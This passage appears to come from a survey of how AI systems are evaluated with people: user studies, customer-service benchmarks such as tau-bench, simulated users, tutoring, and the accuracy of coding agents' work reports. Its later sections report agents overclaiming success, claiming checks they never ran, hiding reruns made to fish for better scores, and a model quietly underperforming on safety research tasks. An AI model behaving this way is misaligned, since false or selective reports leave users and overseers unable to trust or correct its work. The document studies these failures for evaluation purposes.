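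Cheng and colleagues stress the harmful changes, which they link to wording that plays on people's biases. One participant gave up a right answer after reading in the model's analysis that an undiagnosed hearing loss was possible. But participants ignored good advice more often than they made harmful changes. They switched to the model's right answer only 36.4% of the time when they had started with a wrong one, and changed from a right answer to a wrong one 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong. Medical training may explain why these participants relied on the models less than the crowdworkers who checked claims with ChatGPT did. The 12-point gain may also be a little too high, since everyone got a second look at the question and there was no comparison group that did so without AI.

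A Google trial comes closer to testing communication alone, because it kept the underlying model the same and changed how it dealt with people. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, assigned 802 US adults to either an agent that followed a set procedure for preparing a clinic visit or a plain chatbot built on the same model. Both clinicians and participants rated the agent higher, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with each other, so an evaluator can't use one group's opinion in place of the other's. The trial did not measure whether the visits themselves went better. A Google study of 98 real clinic patients also could not show whether its chatbot helped them, because the study had no comparison group (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*,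 2026).

### From a model's score to a user's score

Medicine might be unusual, because patients don't know which symptoms matter. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested the link between a model's own score and its users' scores on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark that most developers report. They put each question 50 times to each of two models, GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and recruited people to answer the same questions alone and with one of the models. Users could phrase their messages however they liked.

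GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 points higher than Llama's when the models worked alone. The gap was 9 points among users who could consult the model immediately, and 5 points among users who had to try the question themselves first. A company choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one might decide differently after seeing the smaller gaps.

The model's accuracy on a question was also a poor predictor of its users' accuracy on that question, with a correlation of about 0.45. Random variation alone can't explain this, because the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users had done exactly as well as the model on every question.

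The answer format used to test a model alone also affects how closely its score matches its users' scores. The two differed by 21 points on average when the models had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, and by 10 points when they could answer freely. Allowing free answers is an easy change, so it is a sensible first step for anyone who wants a benchmark to reflect how well users do.

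Only 34% of the conversations went the way the benchmark assumes, with the user copying the question, the model answering and the user submitting that answer. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which the user ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had left out something essential. So in most of these failures there was no good answer to explain, whereas in the Oxford study the larger loss came after the model had given one.

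Users also corrected the models. Some users reached the right answer on questions that a model nearly always got wrong alone, and in almost half of those conversations, the way the user asked led the model to it. Overall, people using AI corrected 54% of the answers they had first got wrong and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

People who can consult a model while solving a problem may score well by copying its answer, even if they understand little. To avoid this, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, had people discuss with a model how to approach a problem and then solve it without the model, so the model could help only through what they had understood. Models that scored better on their own tended to prepare people better, but the link was inconsistent, and some models helped much more or less than their scores would suggest. For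 tutoring or handing over software, this test is more relevant than one in which people can still consult the model.

Skill at working with a model may also differ from skill at working alone. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports a small pilot in which cognitive ability predicted how accurately people forecast alone but not how well they did with AI. If larger studies confirm this, evaluators will have to balance their groups for more than subject knowledge.

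### Designing a study with readers

To compare explanations fairly, an evaluator needs to keep the answers, right and wrong, the same across versions, as with Kim and Lee's solver and translator, and should randomly assign readers to versions.

Paying ordinary readers is not very expensive. The Oxford participants earned £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and ChatBench's 650 main participants earned at least $3,250 in total. Specialists cost more and are harder to find. Recruitment also takes time, and the Oxford team needed almost eight weeks to collect responses that simulated patients could have produced in an afternoon.

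Studies are often too small for the effects they look for. Suppose that an explanation lowers the share of wrong answers that readers reject from $p_1=47\%$ to $p_2=42\%$, as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 1{,}500$$

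judgments of wrong answers. At four per person, that means nearly 400 people in each group instead of 25, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Studies with 16 or 25 people per group can detect large effects, such as a 26-point rise, but not small ones.

Participants also learn during the test. Cheng and colleagues revealed the right answer after each question, so people could learn some medicine, or how far to trust the model, before the next one. It is safer to withhold the answers until the end. Seeing a question once also affects how a person answers it the second time. ChatBench therefore had some users try each question alone before using the model, which allows a precise before-and-after comparison, while others used the model from the start, as people usually do. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated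 Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives recommendations for studies in which people use the same aid many times.

The share of wrong answers can also affect people's behaviour. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong so that there would be enough errors to measure. Someone used to a model that is nearly always right may check less carefully than their participants did, and so miss more errors.

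By the time a study appears, developers have often replaced the models in it. AutoAnalysis adds new papers automatically, but it accepts only peer-reviewed ones, so it has the same delay. If researchers publish their questions, instructions and individual responses, others can shorten the delay by rerunning only the groups that use a model and reusing the results of people who worked alone. Those results also go out of date eventually. For example, many people in the Oxford control group relied on internet search, and search engines now often put an AI-written answer at the top of the page.

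## How is conduct in a conversation scored along with the result?

In the Oxford medical study, users often left out facts that the chatbot needed. This problem doesn't appear in most benchmarks because they give the model everything it needs in the first message.

A conversation calls for several skills that a single answer does not. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move "my Friday flight" to Sunday. The customer has two flights on Friday, so the agent must ask which one. The customer also wrongly believes that changes to this ticket are free, and the agent should correct this before it charges anything. It has to remember that the customer mentioned a wheelchair at the start, and it may have to talk the customer through approving the payment in a banking app. When the new booking is complete, the agent should say so and stop.

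### A reward with two factors

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released tau-bench in 2024 to test agents in conversations like this one. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent talks to a simulated user that has written instructions about what the customer wants. The agent has a policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings.

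After the conversation, a program checks whether the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for every fact that the task lists as required, as Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues explain in *Lost in Simulation* (2026). The reward is the product of the two checks. For a task with $m$ required facts, it is

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{final database is as expected}]\times\prod_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\text{fact }j\text{ is in the agent's messages}].$$

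Suppose a customer wants to return two shirts and asks how much the refund will be. The policy allows the return, and the refund is $54. The agent enters both returns correctly, so the first factor is 1. It then writes, "All done, your refund is on its way." This message omits the $54, so the second factor is 0 and the reward is 1 × 0 = 0. An agent that mentioned the $54 but entered only one return would also score zero.

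Unlike pure outcome grading, this rule gives a missing message the same weight as a wrong action. But the search for required facts is crude. If the program searches for "54", an agent that writes "fifty-four dollars" fails, and one that writes "you will not get the $54" passes.

### Passing by doing nothing

In some tasks, the right outcome is no change. For example, the agent should refuse when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. If such a task lists no required facts, both factors equal 1 even if the agent does nothing. Zhu and colleagues give this as the reason why an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. The same agent passes 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that prints all the data does slightly better (40% and 9.6%) because it also passes tasks whose required fact is as short as "4".

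Many real agents did worse than the silent one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 14 evaluations on the 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, GPT-5 passed 30% and DeepSeek R1 passed 10%. GPT-5's 30% is 15 tasks, and the silent agent passed 19, so GPT-5 failed at least four tasks that it would have passed by saying nothing. Presumably it made changes that the answer key did not allow. The tasks do test whether an agent can resist a customer who wants a forbidden refund, but a pass doesn't show that the agent looked up the ticket or explained the refusal.

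Several groups have since repaired other faults. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) corrected wrong answer keys and unclear instructions. One airline task had expected the agent to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, so the corrected answer leaves the database unchanged. A silent agent would have failed the old version of this task, but it passes the new one unless the task also requires the agent to state a fact. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Princeton also offers a version with only the other 26.

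Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the March 2026 announcement of the benchmark's third version, describes corrected answers and tighter criteria but does not mention the silent agent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses 50 airline tasks from the second version, still scores them by multiplying the results of the two checks. Under that rule, a silent agent passes any task in which it should change nothing and has no required facts to give. A benchmark could prevent this by requiring the agent to tell the customer why the ticket is not refundable. It could also pair each such task with a nearly identical one in which the agent should act, as *AgentAbstain* (2026) does, so that an agent that never acts would fail one task in each pair.

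### What the reward leaves out

The agent in the shirt example gets a reward of 1 if it returns both shirts and states the $54. It gets the same reward if it also asks for the order number three times, answers curtly and promises the money by tonight, although the shop's policy is a week. The false promise is probably the worst of these faults, because the customer may spend the money before it arrives. In *AppSci-Bench*, an AI judge does score whether the agent followed the policy, but that score doesn't count toward the result.

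The rule also doesn't penalize needless questions. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' actions with those in a successful solution. Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success fell by 96% for each extra or missing change to the airline database, and by 19% for each extra or missing step that only gathered information. They therefore recommend asking the customer to confirm every change, which interrupts about one turn in six. This is sensible advice for an agent that can cancel a booking, but the gap between the two figures partly reflects the scoring rule, since only a wrong change leaves the database in the wrong state.

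In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced tau-bench's simulated user with 451 crowdworkers, who played the customers in all 165 tasks and then rated the agent, GPT-5.2. The survey covered efficiency, the number of questions, the effort of answering them and whether people would use the agent again. Conversations with a reward of 1 and those with a reward of 0 received nearly the same ratings. People judged 70.6% of the zero-reward conversations successful, and 33% of the full-reward ones unsuccessful or only partly successful.

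These disagreements don't prove that the reward was wrong, because customers can't see the database. A customer who has just received a forbidden refund is likely to be satisfied, and one whose request the agent rightly refused may call the conversation unsuccessful. The near-identical ratings are stronger evidence, because customers can judge whether an agent asked too many questions.

An AI judge can't reliably fill in the survey in place of people. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the overall experience by 18%.

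### Guiding someone else's hands

In the original tau-bench, the agent makes all the changes and the customer only talks, but in technical support the customer often has to do the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added phone-company tasks in which the simulated user has a simulated phone. The agent can turn on roaming in the company's system, but only the user can switch off airplane mode. The program then checks whether the phone works, without scoring what the agent said.

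Barres and colleagues ran the same tasks in two ways to separate the difficulty of solving the problem from the difficulty of guiding the user. In one, the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled everything, including the phone. In the other, it had to guide the user. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks with a user, 18 percentage points less than alone, and o4-mini solved 42%, 25 points less.

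Like a study with readers, this method measures communication by its effect. The gap reflects more than the quality of the instructions, though, because the agent working alone also received a summary of the problem and the conditions for success, while the agent with a user had to find out what was wrong. The simulated user also caused some of the losses. People who read 50 of the phone conversations found user errors that made the task impossible in 6% of them.

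The benchmark also varies the customer. One is a patient 41-year-old office administrator who confirms each step. Another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and interrupts with anxious questions. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explicitly model the knowledge gap between expert and novice, so the test measures only indirectly whether an agent adapts its explanations.

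Speech adds the problem of taking turns. In Sierra's voice tasks, the simulated caller may interrupt, call from a noisy café or say "yes" just as the line drops. Text agents that reason before replying completed about 85% of the tasks, while three voice systems completed between 26% and 38% under realistic conditions. The main cause was misheard names and email addresses, so the gap reflects how well the systems hear more than how they conduct the conversation.

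### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want a little at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects a model's performance. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives his hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages.

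A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so the model could make several attempts. Laban and Hayashi also put all the pieces into a single message as a list, to check whether the rewording itself caused any loss. They tested 15 models ten times on each version of each instruction, in more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

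| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, splitting the instruction over several messages lowered the score by an average of 39% of its original value. Laban and Hayashi also report a drop from 90% to 65%, which would be a relative decline of only 28%, but the model-by-model results support the 39% figure. Models kept 95% of their original performance when the pieces were put in one message, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

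The researchers divided the loss into ability and reliability. If $S$ is the set of ten scores that a model gets on one instruction, then

$$\text{ability}=P_{90}(S),\qquad \text{unreliability}=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S),$$

where $P_{90}$ is the score near the top of the ten and $P_{10}$ the score near the bottom. Ability fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For a model whose good runs score 95 and bad runs 70, changes of this size would lower the good runs to about 80 and the bad runs to about 27.

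The definitions account for part of this contrast. Four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 and 100. If a model goes from ten correct answers in ten to three in ten, its $P_{90}$ stays at 100 and its $P_{10}$ drops from 100 to 0. The whole loss then counts as lost reliability, even if the model has become worse at the task. The result does show that models could often still succeed, because their top scores would also have fallen if they had become unable to do the tasks.

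Laban and Hayashi found that the models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to them. Reasoning models did no better, and their longer replies left more room for assumptions. When the user repeated everything at the end, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below its original 93.0, and a real user wouldn't know which turn was the last.

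These models date from 2025 or earlier. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *From Questions to Decisions* that newer models also do badly when facts are missing. They gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts. Between 5% and 28% of a model's first plans were unworkable when it had all the facts, compared with between 58% and 98% when some were missing. One important difference between the two experiments is that Laban and Hayashi's simulated user keeps supplying facts whatever the model does, while the planning models had to ask for them.

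### Scoring the questions

A benchmark can score whether a model asks a question, what it asks about and whether it uses the reply. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three agents on 100 office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A higher rate isn't always better, because an agent can sometimes succeed without the missing detail.

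*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores the content of a model's questions, deducting 4 of 10 points if they miss the most important unknown. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the user reveals more information only when asked, and a checklist records which missing facts the model failed to obtain. In one version of the test, users confidently state something false, and the model has to correct them before it can help.

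Tang and colleagues also check for needless questions. Their tasks leave out some facts that change the best plan and some similarly worded ones that don't, and they compare the rates at which an agent uncovers each kind. An agent that asks about everything would uncover all the facts of both kinds, so the difference would be zero. The four models uncovered between 39% and 52% of the facts that mattered and between 32% and 41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly better than an agent that picks its questions at random.

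*PersonaCUABench* (2026) found a similar lack of focus among agents that operate a computer for simulated users. When the task was to find information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of 609 questions from all the models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with the task's requirements. Some of the questions about things the user had already said may have been requests for confirmation, which users sometimes want.

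Good questions did not always help either. On information tasks, agents asked about an omitted requirement 33 times and eventually met it in ten of those cases (30%). When the original request included the same requirements, agents met 61% of them. The simulated users probably caused part of this gap, since 9% of their replies contradicted the task.

### When the right answer is the wrong move

Suppose a pupil adds 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 and gets 15. One tutor replies, "It's 16." Another asks, "What did you have before you added the 7?" A program that looks for "16" would give the first reply full marks and the second none. But the second reply lets the pupil find the mistake and perhaps avoid it next time.

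In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) score solving and teaching separately. For teaching, they trained a reward model to distinguish expert teachers' replies from novices', which it did with high accuracy. Models that solved problems well did not necessarily teach well. The two abilities appeared to trade off, depending on how far developers had specialised a model for tutoring.

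The trade-off between solving and teaching may not be inherent, since a tutor who can't solve a problem will have trouble finding the pupil's error. It probably arises because training a model to give full solutions makes it more likely to give them, while training it to hold back reduces its skill at solving. The teaching score also shows only that a reply resembles an expert's. To find out whether pupils learn more, an evaluator would have to test them afterwards without the tutor, as Shi and colleagues did.

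*From Solver to Tutor* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that tests teaching in two parts. In the first, a model reads an unfinished lesson and writes the tutor's next reply, which is scored against six teaching principles. The second tests basic tutoring skills one at a time. Models are easy to compare because they all continue the same lesson, but this design can't show how a model handles confusion caused by its own earlier replies.

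### Simulated customers and real ones

Most of these tests rely on simulated users, which poorly predicted how real people fared in the Oxford study. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in customer service when they compared 31 simulators with crowdworkers. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tau-bench tasks with the crowdworkers and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The table shows how often messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, had certain features.

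| Share of the customer's messages | Real people | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users tend to give their name, email address and order number at once, so the agent never has to ask, whereas a real customer might write, "Hi, I need help with a return," and wait. Simulated users also complain less than real customers do when the agent makes a mistake. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and neither were four models trained specifically to imitate users. In a small trial, instructing one simulator to behave more like the people in the study made it less realistic overall.

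Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete 18 of the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks where the agent never succeeded with a simulated user to tasks where it always did, so its average success rate with the simulator was 50%. Its average with Americans was 45.2%, close to the simulated figure because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, and with 39.0% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

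The first of these gaps is partly due to chance. Each simulated rate came from only five attempts, and an agent that solves a task one time in five will fail all five attempts about a third of the time.

The simulator also predicted results less accurately for some groups of people than for others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. A benchmark with a single simulated customer would produce one success rate for everyone, which would hide this difference.

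Switching only the simulator can also change an agent's score. On all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If two companies test their agents with different simulators, a nine-point lead may come entirely from the choice of simulator.

When all agents face the same simulator, their ranking will be wrong only if the simulator helps some of them more than others. This is plausible, because a simulated customer who volunteers everything helps an agent that never asks questions more than one that does. Neither study tested this, since each used essentially one agent to compare people with simulators. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents first, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds.

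The smaller set still has to be large enough to distinguish between agents. If one agent succeeds with 64% of people and another with 74%, detecting the difference takes about 330 conversations per agent, by the same formula as for studies with readers. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,400.

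## Do AI agents give an accurate and usable account of their work?

A customer who chats with an airline's agent sees every message and can object as soon as something goes wrong, but a programmer who hands an agent a day's work may see only a closing report and a list of changed files. The longer the task, the more the report has to leave out. An agent that ran hundreds of commands has to pick a few to report, and the user can't see what it omitted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) adds that other agents also rely on these reports when they resume a job in a new session.

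In one of their cases, a user complained that a program's database had missing tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found only then that its code discarded every instruction for creating a table, because each one began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, so a list of changed files would have seemed to confirm its report.

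A good report has to be true and include what the reader needs to decide what to do next, such as the warning about the accounting export in the note on the billing bug. The reader also has to be able to review the work in a reasonable time. A report can meet one of these requirements but not another. "I updated the payment module" may be true of a change that also deletes last year's invoices. A 40-page report may not mention the deletion until page 31. A short, candid report may come with 6,000 changed lines that nobody has time to read.

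### Would a maintainer accept the work?

Unit tests don't check whether other people can review and maintain code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its patches and found none that a project could merge (add to its main code) without further work. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, and one did not correctly do what the task asked. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch.

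Four patches is a small sample, both projects have high standards, and METR's staff had not written the original code. METR (2026) therefore asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI patches for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. All but 31 of the AI patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

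Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure as the standard for the agents:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance}=\frac{\text{share of the agent's patches accepted}}{0.68}.$$

An agent with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. Even with this allowance, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark's, and they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor code quality, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't fix the problem.

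The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR therefore claims only that a benchmark score overstates how useful the agents' patches are as submitted, not that agents are incapable of passing review.

### What FrontierCode grades

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark based on the maintainer's decision about whether to accept a change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything, whether it passes the project's build and style checks, whether the agent's own tests are meaningful, whether the change stays within scope, and how good the code is.

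Several of these criteria are checked automatically. For example, a program runs the agent's tests on the old, faulty code to find out whether they are meaningful. The tests should fail, since a test that passes on the faulty code can't be detecting the fault. A language model grades more subjective qualities such as readability. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse any change that failed them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

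Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers in October. It also emphasises thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the user mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Grok 4.7 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. In November, Anthropic announced a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These are average marks, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. That share must be at least as high as the average mark, because a solution that fails any blocker scores zero and the rest score at most 100%.

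None of FrontierCode's six areas covers what the agent tells the user. The closest is code quality, which includes whether collaborators can still read the code. One task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same, but the solution failed a blocker because the lines could end up in different places if somebody later changed the function. This criterion helps the next programmer, as clear comments do. But the model that grades code quality reads only the changed code, so FrontierCode, like a test suite, would give the two notes on the billing bug the same grade.

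### How often are reports false?

Yang and colleagues checked the accuracy of agents' reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435 that described work on a task. One researcher compared every report with the log of what the agent had done, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%. Accounting only for sampling error, the true rate could be between about 33% and 42%.

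Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged it. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. The rest misreported what the agent had observed, credited a result to the wrong evidence or gave a faulty technical explanation. Overstated success may make up a smaller share of all inaccurate claims, because users can only challenge errors they notice, and a broken feature is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of a working one.

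Resolving a challenged claim took another 4.3 user messages on average and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time the user spent reading and typing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions.

A smaller study suggests that reports claiming completion deserve the most suspicion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents, compared final reports with logs and files. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine said the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. In four cases, the agent said that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never been run. Part of the contrast is probably because a report of failure makes fewer claims that a log could contradict.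 Even so, a reviewer with little time should check claims of completion first.

Agents also misreport what they have checked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. Some false reports may be honest mistakes, since an agent can't warn anyone about an error it hasn't noticed. In another experiment the paper cites, agents flagged a tool's explicit error message in 91% of trials, but flagged a wrong value that looked plausible in only 59%.

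Before releasing a model, developers now check whether it misreports its work. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 may pass on claims from subagents (helper agents that do part of a job) without verifying them. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done weaker work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

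### True statements that mislead

Research write-ups are a harder case, because a paper can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5's brought no real improvement.

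Both write-ups suggested more success than this. When the agents got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a good score by luck. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The agents' logs show that they knew reruns could have this effect. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

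The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had drawn on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". The faults were in selection, emphasis and attribution, and a reader would have had to read the logs to find them. The newer GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human method, rebuilt part of that method and got the highest score, but didn't mention the method either.

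Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found almost the opposite fault. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents wrote papers, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed them as they would a conference submission.

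| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The reviewers rejected both papers, mainly because the experiments were weak and the evidence didn't support the conclusions. They also criticized the writing. One called it "dense and heavily hedged", to the point of hiding what the agent had done and found. The other couldn't tell which details mattered. The researchers had already sent back the first versions as unreadable and asked for a more accessible rewrite. The paper on personas had no illustrations in its main text, while the human-written paper had 15.

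Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their experiments. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five.

The hedging seems to have come partly from how the agents handled criticism. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the research was unsound, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of running better experiments. In its own final review, one agent complained of a 40-line block that "argues with hypothetical reviewers". Each caveat may have been justified, but together they made the findings hard to pick out. A grader who counted only false claims would have rated these papers highly.

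Both experiments are small. Epoch AI used one research problem, and Kirgis and colleagues used two. Their reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had themselves spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. However, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. More recent models still seem to fall short in professional work generally. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

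### Scoring a report claim by claim

An evaluator can score a report by listing its claims, checking each against the log and the files, and counting the false claims and important omissions. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives a procedure for claims such as "I verified this". The evaluator finds the command that would support the claim, confirms that it returned relevant data, and checks that the data support what the agent wrote. Reading one source doesn't count as "cross-referencing", and printing a command without running it doesn't count as a check.

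Take a library that asks an agent to copy its members' records to a new database. The agent reports:

> All 12,400 member records are in the new database. I checked that the phone numbers came across correctly, and all 38 tests pass. The old database is unchanged. Last night's backup finished before I started.

| Claim | What the log and files contain | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,400 records are in the new database | The new database holds all 12,400 | Supported |
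| The phone numbers came across correctly | The agent compared 20 of them | Unsupported |
| All 38 tests pass | They passed, but the agent then changed the copying program and didn't rerun them | Unsupported |
| The old database is unchanged | It matches a copy made before the job | Supported |
| The backup finished before the job began | The backup's log is missing | Unresolved |

The marks follow Yang and colleagues' rules. A claim needs evidence for its full scope and for the final state of the work, so 20 matching phone numbers don't support a claim about all of them. An unsupported claim may still be true, since every phone number may be correct. If the relevant records are missing, the claim stays unresolved and doesn't count against the agent.

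The evaluator also has to look for what the report leaves out. The new database requires an email address, so the agent filled in a made-up one for 212 members who had none, and the report doesn't mention this. The omission matters because the library is about to send reminders by email. The report therefore has two unsupported claims and one important omission. The agent also renamed a temporary file without mentioning it, but that omission isn't important because it wouldn't change anything the librarian does. Evaluators should list the important facts from the log before they read the report, because a smooth report can make it hard to notice what is missing.

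An accurate version would be hardly any longer:

> All 12,400 member records are in the new database. I entered a placeholder for the 212 members who had no email address. It needs to be replaced before you send reminders. I compared 20 phone numbers, and they matched. I changed the copying program after the tests passed and have not rerun them. The old database is unchanged.

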